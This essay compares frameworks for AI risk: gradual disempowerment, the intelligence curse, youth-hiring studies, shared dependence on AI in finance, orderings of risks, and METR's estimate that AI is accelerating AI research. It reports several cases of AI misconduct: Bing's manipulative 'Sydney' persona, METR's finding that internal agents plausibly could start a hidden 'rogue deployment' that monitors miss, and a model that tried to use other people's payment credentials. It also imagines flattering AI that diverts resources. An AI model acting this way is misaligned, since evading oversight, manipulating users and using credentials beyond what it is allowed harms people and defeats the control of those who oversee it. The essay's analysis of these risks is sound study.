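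Culture has also depended on people, because beliefs and customs spread from person to person. A belief that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. AI can now write, spread and even consume cultural material, which weakens this limit on harmful beliefs. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody and manipulative. Users wrote so much about Sydney that the character entered the training data of later models, and unrelated models would adopt it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

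States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and willing recruits gave many governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread between these systems through the same connections that might let them correct each other, with the state restraining companies and public opinion restraining the state. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that grows rich by automating work could likewise lobby for lighter rules, automate more under those rules, and then have more money for lobbying.

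People could live well but decide little, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. It compares this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their communities remain marginal in the states around them. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

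None of these steps requires an AI system to want power or disobey anyone. Supporters of this model can therefore regard the loss of human influence as the main risk even if developers solve alignment, because each system might do what the company that bought it wants while the companies together stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

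### A government that lives on AI profits

Tax revenue is the clearest example of how the incentives could change. In a hypothetical country, the government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, both before and after AI takes over most work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,850 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 45 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 570 |
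| Wage earners' share of revenue | 69% | 7% |

The government now has more than twice as much to spend, 615 instead of 260. But suppose a school programme costs 10 a year and eventually raises wages by a tenth. Before the change, the programme brings in an extra 18 in tax, which more than covers its cost, but afterwards it brings in only 4.5. If AI companies threatened to move a tenth of the country's profits abroad, the government would risk losing 57, which is more than all its wage earners pay in tax. A finance minister who thinks only about revenue will listen to the companies first, even though nobody has lost any legal rights.

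The government could fund the schools anyway, or share the profits among its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that now depends on its citizens for money would instead be paying them an income out of AI profits, and a ruling party could threaten to cut payments to a region that voted against it.

Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that people automatically lose political influence when the economy no longer needs their work. Most no longer work, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. A defender of the model can answer that pensioners live among relatives who still work and pay taxes, in states that workers shaped. Both points seem right. Votes can protect people who produce little, but no democracy has tested whether votes alone would be enough if that described almost everybody.

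### The intelligence curse

Rentier states live largely on money that their citizens don't earn, and most of them sell oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) builds on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who gets money from natural resources has little reason to educate people or tax them. The "intelligence curse" is the same incentive with AI as the source of money, because companies and governments would gain more by investing in AI than in people.

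Drago and Laine think the new curse would be stronger. Oil runs out, so an oil state has a long-term reason to develop other industries, and it still needs people to run its army and ministries. AI would keep improving and could also do those jobs.

Oil states vary more than the word "curse" suggests. Drago and Laine quote political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. They also earned similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the wealth.

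Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers see to their survival. A ruler who fears a revolt may buy support with hospitals and schools. This makes the intelligence curse more worrying, because AI that watches and polices the population could remove rulers' fear of revolt as well as their need for workers.

Norway avoided the resource curse. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest and healthiest in the world. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and research that Drago and Laine cited found that states with strong democracies generally avoided the political damage oil did elsewhere. The lesson for AI would be to strengthen institutions before the money arrives. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue, and most Norwegians of working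 age have jobs, so Norway's example doesn't show that a democracy can survive when the state barely needs its workers.

### Davidson's objection: people own the machines

Tom Davidson, the coup researcher, accepts that human work may lose its value but rejects the conclusion that humanity as a whole would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes, he points out that if AI does all the work and earns no pay, all the income goes to the people who own the companies, computers and land. In the invented country, these owners receive the 2,850 in profits.

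Davidson accepts that AI systems might one day earn their own money. He expects competition between copies to push their pay down towards the cost of running them, and thinks governments could tax any surplus at more than 50%. He also sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI own property, since an investor can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, leave it unsupervised, and still keep the profits.

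He makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most films and news, but people with money would still choose what to watch. People who let an AI companion ruin their lives would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

A few governments and companies lead in AI, and Davidson asks why their leaders, including the presidents of the United States and China and a handful of chief executives, would let themselves lose control when they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. He therefore expects a few people to gain the influence that everyone else loses, with market forces concentrating power without a coup. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment, and he would leave most of the work on it until its effects begin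 to show.

### Kulveit's reply: owning is different from controlling

Jan Kulveit, replying in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, summarised the economic objection as the idea that "everyone owns index funds" and the state taxes AI. He argued that neither would work as smoothly as it sounds.

An index fund spreads its money across many companies, which protects investors only if those companies include the ones that grow. Suppose all listed companies are worth 100 in total and a pension fund owns 1 per cent of them. Over 20 years they double in value to 200, while private AI firms that the fund can't buy grow from almost nothing to 1,800. The fund is twice as rich, but its share of the value of all companies has fallen from about 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a historical parallel in the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial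 revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

Taxes and property rights also depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, when every bank account already relies on the law. The best answer is that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone who lives entirely on investments or state payments has no other income, so a government that broke its promises even once could do permanent damage.

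These arguments explain how most people could lose out, but they don't answer the objection, because the private AI firms in the example also have human owners. Kulveit's more important point is that legal ownership may stop giving people control. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected money for medieval kings. Those kings could set taxes and spend the proceeds, but the present king has almost no say in either.

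Kulveit expects AI inside a large institution to serve the institution rather than the person who nominally runs it. A ministry's AI would draft laws, advise on them and carry them out in the ministry's interests, while the minister signed the papers. If the AI instead obeyed the president personally, the republic would become something close to a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects officials and citizens to resist that.

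Another commenter noticed a weakness in the royal example, since English kings didn't lose their power imperceptibly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those two. That looks more like a takeover followed by surrenders. Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't notice that a system was working around them and change its goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people.

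Kulveit's argument is more convincing for government ministers than for founders who own most of their company. Ministers already rely on civil servants whose work they can't fully check, so AI could make an existing weakness worse. A majority owner can replace managers or close a division, and it is harder to see how they would lose that power unnoticed.

### What remains in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for a system that does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well. AI of that kind could serve every company and ministry and still leave people with little influence. Davidson replied that if AI were even that well aligned, he would be far less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

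Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling AI that never tries to seize power but diverts most resources to worthless projects of its own. People who use it get ahead of people who refuse, and they adopt beliefs that make this seem reasonable. Flattering AI sells better than truthful AI, so hardly anyone hears a clear warning. He found this scenario more convincing than he expected, but still thought such large cultural changes were unlikely.

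People who fear misaligned superintelligence also challenge Davidson. In *Dos Capital*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on property rights to waving a handwritten claim of ownership at the sea. This objection would defeat Davidson's argument about owners only if AI systems would ignore the law, so it belongs to the alignment-based model. Kulveit's claim is interesting because it is supposed to hold even if AI systems obey the law.

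Both men think that most people could lose most of their influence. They disagree about whether the remaining owners and leaders would lose it too. Existing evidence can't settle this, because no large economy has stopped needing human work.

### Young workers in 2026

The harm that economists can measure now is much narrower. Drago and Laine predicted in April 2025 that companies would first stop hiring junior staff and only later dismiss more senior staff. Several studies published in 2026 looked for the first of these changes.

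The largest study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used US records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or assist with.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the three least exposed groups rose by about 10 per cent. If both numbers had started at 100, they would have ended at about 89 and 110. The headline gap of 19 per cent is the difference between those two values as a share of 110. About half of the gap therefore reflects growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost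 their jobs.

By the same measure, the gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent and employment in the most exposed group by about 4 per cent, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no sign of widespread job losses. Firms mainly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. The declines came in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with their own work.

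AI is a plausible cause, but the study can't prove it. The gap remains after excluding technology firms and controlling for remote work and each occupation's exposure to rising interest rates. But it shrinks after controlling for education, and some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the three economists' summary, also reports that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had called the diagnosis flawed in a critique of an earlier version of the study, which used a different method and reported a 16 per cent decline.

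Evidence from France is similar. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the change at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring for office jobs.

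But fewer people also left their jobs, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Employment totals can therefore hide the harm to newcomers. If a company hires eight people instead of ten and loses eight instead of ten, its headcount is the same either way, but the two young people it would have hired have to look for work elsewhere.

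Statistics Canada, by contrast, found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. A weak economy can also reduce youth hiring. The American gap is harder to explain by a weak economy because it is between young people in different occupations during the same months.

All of this evidence comes from an early stage of adoption. A Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, by Genre and Parpais, found that about two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that research can't yet determine the total effect on jobs, because the period is short and firms' use of AI is still modest.

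### Why the job figures don't test the long-run claim

These studies measure employment, but the long-run claim is about influence. A 23-year-old who can't find office work has suffered a real loss, but she can still vote, and her government still gets most of its money from people who work. Mass unemployment in the 1930s did great harm even though human labour was still needed.

Good job figures would be equally inconclusive, because they could precede a collapse in wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a time as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete.

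Data can still show whether the first link in the chain holds, that firms replace people when AI becomes able to do their work. The American findings give that link some support. A closer test would compare an industry's output with the number of people it employs. In computer programming, France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), noted that employment had fallen over the past two years in both the United States and France, while the value the industry added was rising. If that pattern spread to most industries, it would be much stronger evidence than a bad year for graduates, though it would not show whether governments would stop listening to the people affected.

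### When many institutions rely on the same AI

Systemic harm can also happen faster, if banks, hospitals or power companies depend on the same few AI systems. Suppose ten banks each use a different model to decide who gets a loan, and each model has a 1 per cent chance a year of a flaw that ruins its bank. The chance that two or more banks fail in the same year is only about 0.4 per cent, and the others can usually take over their customers. If all ten use the same model, the average number of failures is unchanged, but on average once in a hundred years they all fail together, and none of them can take over the others' customers.

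The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) that 75 per cent of the firms they surveyed already used AI. The top three model providers accounted for 44 per cent of the model providers that firms named, and the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud providers named. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness shared by widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks at once. It also worried that trading systems built on similar models might all sell in a crisis and make prices fall further.

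In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. AI played no special part, and most services recovered within days because staff knew how to restart the machines or work without them. Recovery would be much harder for a bank that had replaced its loan officers with AI. Such heavy dependence makes a failure worse and the AI harder to switch off. Some researchers fear that many such weaknesses could accumulate and end in a sudden collapse.

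Since January 2025, EU law has let supervisors directly oversee critical technology suppliers to financial firms. Supervisors can also require banks to keep a working alternative. These remedies are fairly ordinary, which is one reason to think shared dependence is easier to address than the loss of a whole population's bargaining power.

A crash in the shares of AI companies is a separate danger, because it could happen even if every AI system worked. INSEE expects a sharp correction would have a major effect on the American economy, but cites the International Monetary Fund's view that the risk of a bubble is lower than during the dot-com boom. A crash might slow gradual disempowerment, since companies would have less money to spend on replacing people.

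### Signs that the process is under way

Labour's share of national income is the most obvious indicator to watch. It is a better early sign than wages, which could keep rising while profits rise much faster. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* says that owners of capital in rich countries have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of income, so a share well above 40 per cent would be a break with the past.

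State revenue matters to whether people who lose income also lose influence. Drago and Laine suggest comparing rich countries' budgets with those of resource states. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) complicate this test with a scheme in which taxes on labour raise most revenue today, taxes on consumption take over once human labour has little value, and taxes on capital become the main source only when AI itself is at the centre of the economy. A government could therefore stop depending on workers well before company taxes dominated its budget.

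| Indicator | Recent level | Change that would point to disempowerment | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | About 60% in the United States | A fall that continues through booms and recessions | A few very high salaries can hold the share up |
| Company taxes as a share of state revenue | 11.5% on average in OECD countries in 2022 | A rise towards the share that resource income has in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%) | A short profit boom or a new tax rate |
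| Taxes on wages as a share of state revenue | Varies by country | A lasting fall, whichever tax replaces them | A government may cut these taxes to help workers |
| Large business decisions and spending without human approval | No regular statistics | A steady rise, above all where nobody can reverse the decision | Managers may formally approve what they no longer understand |

The last indicator comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. This indicator would help settle their dispute with Davidson. If shareholders and ministers can still overrule their AI systems, and sometimes do so even when it leaves them worse off, Davidson's picture of a few powerful owners is the better guide. The account by Kulveit and colleagues is the better guide if shareholders and ministers still collect the income but can no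 longer change what the systems do.

Changes in government spending as wage taxes shrink would show whether the incentive is as strong as the model assumes. If democracies keep paying for schools and hospitals even when these services no longer bring in revenue, voting is protecting people even though their work no longer gives governments a reason to. If services get worse first in the countries that depend least on wage taxes, and elections don't reverse the cuts, that will be much stronger evidence for the intelligence curse than the comparison with oil.

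## Judging which failure comes first and which one binds

It would take many years of budgets and elections to find out whether governments stop serving people whose work they no longer need. A coup, a pandemic or an AI takeover could happen well before then. The slower failure could still be the binding risk, so we can't rank the risks by timing alone.

An analyst can judge timing and importance separately. The first step is to list the conditions each failure requires and estimate when each condition will be in place. The second is to ask, ignoring those dates, which failure would most reduce the chance of a good outcome.

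### Dating the conditions

The conditions for a catastrophe are easier to date than the catastrophe itself, because people can usually observe them. For example, researchers can test whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory, even though nobody knows the year of the first AI-assisted epidemic. Most conditions concern what AI can do, how widely people use it, who has access to it, or which institutions are too weak to stop the harm.

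| | Capability | Adoption | Access | Institutional weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment-based | AI can evade its overseers and hold on to power | Heavy use inside one AI company may be enough | The system can reach money and other computers | Monitors miss the attempt, or staff ignore them |
| Political-regulatory | AI can do the work of soldiers and officials | Armies and ministries rely on it | A few people command it | Courts and legislatures can't stop them |
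| Long-tail | AI lets far more people cause extreme damage, or fails in a way that spreads | Very little for an attack, a great deal for an infrastructure failure | Attackers get a capable model | Repairs, vaccines or emergency services come too late |
| Economic-systemic | AI does most paid work for less than a human wage | Most of the economy uses it | Most employers can buy it | Voters can't claim a share of the income or reverse the change |

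A failure can't happen until all of its conditions are in place, so the last condition to be met sets the earliest date. Suppose a coup needs reliable military robots, an army that depends on them and a single office in command, and a forecaster gives each an even chance of being in place by 2035. If the conditions are independent, the chance that a coup will be possible by then is only one in eight. It rises towards one half if the same event, such as a war, would bring about all three.

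At the end of 2026, the conditions for serious cyberattacks are more complete than those for any other failure. With their safeguards off, the best models can break into a hardened test network for a few hundred dollars if nobody is actively defending it, and criminals already use weaker models. The capability for biological attacks may be close behind. In January, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making a bioweapon (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The timing of a biological attack therefore depends partly on how long the safeguards hold and on when a model that anyone can download catches up.

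For an AI takeover, the early conditions are plausibly in place but the later ones are not. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. But a company that notices a small deployment can shut it down. A takeover also needs systems that can hold out after people start looking for them.

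It is hard to predict when the conditions for a coup might be met because they depend on political decisions. A government could put one office in command of its autonomous weapons within a day, or refuse to for decades. The economic failure is the furthest from happening, since almost every large organisation still depends on human work.

### Published orderings

Amodei published two orderings of AI risks in 2026 that look contradictory. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he put AI autonomy (systems acting against human wishes) at the top of a list of five. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, he treated cyber risk as already present and thought that biological risk might soon follow and that serious risk from autonomy might not be far behind.

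In the January list, Amodei asks a different question: what should a national security adviser worry about if a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared around 2027? The adviser might fear that the country is hostile, that terrorists will use its people, that a dictator or company already controls it, that it will disrupt the world economy, or that rapid change will have destabilising side effects. For several of these worries, Amodei assumes that an earlier one is unfounded. He asks about terrorists on the assumption that the country follows instructions, and about the economy on the assumption that it is no security threat at all. This is a sensible way to make sure a list has no gaps, but it doesn't indicate when each harm would occur.

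Amodei's emphasis later shifted again. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September he named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. In June he had wanted mandatory tests of AI's ability to do this because it could speed up cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Automated AI research is therefore better treated as something that brings other risks closer than as a separate entry in the ranking.

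Another ordering follows the life of an AI system. Training can produce misalignment, deployment lets people misuse the system, and diffusion through the economy creates systemic risks, while competition makes all three worse. The ordering's author concedes that the risks almost certainly won't arrive in this order, since a fairly weak system could be enough for catastrophic misuse. Different systems are also at different stages at the same time. While one company trains a new model, criminals may be misusing last year's and employers may be reorganising their offices around an older one.

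Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. They reach the second only if they survive the first, and then they somehow have to stay in control while AI is better than them at almost everything. Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment to be the default result, and thinks it could take only a few years.

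Mowshowitz also distinguishes the moment when people die from the earlier moment when they can no longer realistically prevent it. The earlier moment is more useful to estimate because it is the deadline for acting. If an economy will take 20 years to push people out but voters will lose the power to reverse this after eight, they have eight years to act.

The World Internet Conference ranks risks by the harm already visible. It finds the greatest present pressure in misuse and crime, information integrity, and critical systems such as hospitals and power supplies. Part of its evidence comes from an OECD monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor recorded about 2,700 in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, and the 2026 count had passed 4,600 by the end of August. The conference warns that the growth may partly reflect changes in press coverage and collection methods.

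If a failure can happen only once, a ranking based on incidents will always put it near the bottom, however likely it is. The World Internet Conference partly avoids this problem by judging urgency separately from potential consequences. It judges urgency by how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene, and consequences by how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Both judgements are qualitative, with no numerical thresholds, so two readers could place the same risk differently.

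| Ordering | What comes first | What comes later | What the order is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks, then AI autonomy | Expected date |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI autonomy | Destructive misuse, seizure of power, economic disruption, indirect effects | Logic |
| Life of a system | Misalignment | Misuse, then systemic risk | Stage at which the risk arises |
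| Mowshowitz's phases | Misalignment and catastrophic misuse | Gradual disempowerment | What people have to survive first |
| World Internet Conference | Misuse, false information, failures in critical systems | Social and structural harm, catastrophic risks | Harm visible now |

These orderings are mostly compatible, but none of them shows which risk is binding. Determining that requires estimating how likely each failure is to prevent a good outcome.

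### Surviving all four risks

Suppose that a good outcome requires getting through all four kinds of failure, and that the tail event would come first. The probabilities in the table are invented. Each is the chance that a failure permanently rules out a good outcome, assuming that people have survived the risks listed above it.

The chance of surviving everything is 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 63 per cent.

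| Risk | Probability | Chance of a good outcome without this risk | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tail | 3% | 64.8% | 1.9 |
| Political | 10% | 69.8% | 7.0 |
| Alignment | 10% | 69.8% | 7.0 |
| Economic | 20% | 78.6% | 15.7 |

The economic risk is binding by a wide margin, although it comes last. If S is the chance of surviving all four risks and p is the probability of one of them, removing that risk gains:

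gain = S × p / (1 − p)

This formula doesn't depend on the order of the risks, so the risk with the highest conditional probability always binds. The tail event ends three in every hundred futures. Preventing it saves fewer than two, because about a third of those futures then fail in some other way.

The calculation assumes that any one failure is enough to spoil the outcome, that all four failures are equally bad, and that removing one risk leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. It also compares the benefits of removing each risk completely, but does not account for the resources this would take or whether anyone knows how to do it.

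Even if these assumptions hold, the binding risk isn't always the one to work on first. A government that put all its effort into the economic risk could lose everything to a tail event next year. If the economic failure is 15 years away, it may be better to reduce the tail risk first and then move the same people to the economic one. This plan fails if preparing for the economic risk also takes 15 years, for example because a country has to build new tax systems and institutions before companies become powerful enough to block them.

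### What reverses the order

The probabilities are the most obvious figures to dispute. If the alignment risk is 40 per cent instead of 10, the chance of a good outcome falls to 42 per cent. Solving alignment would then add 28 points, while removing the economic risk would add 10. With the other figures unchanged, alignment becomes the binding risk once its probability passes 20 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it far above that, while Carlsmith's published estimates are below it.

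Whether a harm is permanent can change the result just as much. The 20 per cent in the example is the chance of an economic failure that people can never undo. If there is a 20 per cent chance of severe economic harm but later governments could reverse three-quarters of such cases, the chance of permanent economic failure is 5 per cent. The chance of a good outcome is then 75 per cent, and removing the economic risk adds only about 4 points, compared with about 8 for removing the alignment or political risk.

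Which risk binds also depends on the time horizon. Someone whose goal is to reach 2035 safely can ignore an economic failure that could not become permanent before 2045. Without that failure, the chance of success is 79 per cent, and the alignment and political risks tie as the binding ones, at about 9 points each.

The tail risk is the hardest to make binding, because it must be more probable than each of the others. At a probability of 3 per cent, it would be binding only for someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved, trusts political institutions and expects economic harm to be reversible. It would also be binding for someone who thinks a civilisation-ending pandemic is much more likely than 3 per cent.

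### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute several of these inputs in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. Such technologies change society a great deal, but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people have to change how they work before the products make much difference.

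Their main historical example is electricity, whose benefits hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Replacing a steam engine with an electric one saved little, and the large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, with new training and management.

They also argue that adoption figures exaggerate how much people use AI. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. In high-stakes settings, safety concerns slow adoption further. A sepsis-prediction tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics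 for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss, by which they mean that research may show the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee, and more research won't remove the uncertainty.

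They expect the risk to be low because organisations try a new system on unimportant work before they trust it with important decisions. A system that takes instructions too literally should therefore fail early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that if AI is a normal technology, systemic risks become far more important than catastrophic ones. Its list of systemic risks includes job losses, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and concentration of power, so it covers parts of both the political-regulatory and economic-systemic frameworks.

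This only partly supports treating the economic risk as binding, because they also think systemic harms are unlikely to be existential. In the survival example, their view would reduce both the 10 per cent for alignment and the 20 per cent for permanent economic loss. Their ranking makes most sense if a good outcome means a fair and free society over the next few decades, not just one that can still recover. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about slow change but think it could become permanent, so the two camps can agree on which risk to put first for different reasons.

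Like the World Internet Conference, the two leave out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. Neither ranking therefore helps much in judging an AI-enabled coup.

### METR's estimate of faster progress

Evidence published in November 2026 makes it harder to be confident that everything will move slowly. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

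Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

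METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The company's own figures support the same conclusion, though. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below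 a doubling, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must now contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast.

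Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without more experiments requires nine times as much work, because three squared is nine. Cotra puts that multiple at about four to nine. She raises her estimate for today to around ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

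Cotra says naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that AI may be less than a year from fully taking over its own improvement, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. A single year of data from one company is a weak basis for such a forecast. Because ideas run out, as Cotra points out, AI also has to help more and more just to keep progress at its present speed.

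### Does faster capability mean faster harm?

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that more capable AI is not necessarily more widely adopted. They wrote in 2025 that the speed of progress in AI methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's effects, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and that their argument would hold even if this progress became arbitrarily fast. They could add that METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. In their view, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work, so a model can pass a bar exam without being able to run a legal case.

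This is a good answer for the economic-systemic framework. A better model alone doesn't reorganise a hospital or persuade a court to accept its decisions. But adoption may be speeding up too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covers. Revenue is a better measure here than the number of users, because people who use AI heavily usually pay more. But revenue doesn't show how much of the spending goes on important decisions, and growth from a small base can't stay that fast for long.

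The answer is much weaker for misalignment. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside has heard of it, and a rogue deployment could start there without any hospital or ministry adopting the model first. METR's estimate is itself evidence of very fast adoption in the kind of workplace that builds the next models.

The robot thief example has also become less reassuring. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to use other people's payment credentials, and Anthropic's pre-release checks had not pointed to anything so severe. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that nobody had put the model in charge of anything important, but the incident still shows that a system can pass its early tests and fail later.

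Attackers don't have to wait for slow institutions either, since a criminal gang has no safety regulator and can start using a new model the day it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders benefit too, because they can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. That works well when owners update their software quickly, but badly for equipment that a hospital replaces every 15 years.

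Another of their predictions has had a mixed result. They expected that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the British experiments from 2026, AI raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did. But the two had already objected to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity voluntarily. The result shows that AI can outdo professionals at persuasion, but not that it can talk people into something dangerous.

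Faster progress therefore brings forward the failures in some frameworks more than those in others. In a hypothetical example, an alignment failure needs six years of progress at the old pace and one year of use inside a company, so it becomes possible after seven years. An economic failure needs four years of progress and 20 years of adoption, so it becomes possible after 24. If progress doubles in speed but adoption doesn't, the wait for the alignment failure falls by almost half, to four years, while the wait for the economic failure falls by less than a tenth, to 22 years.

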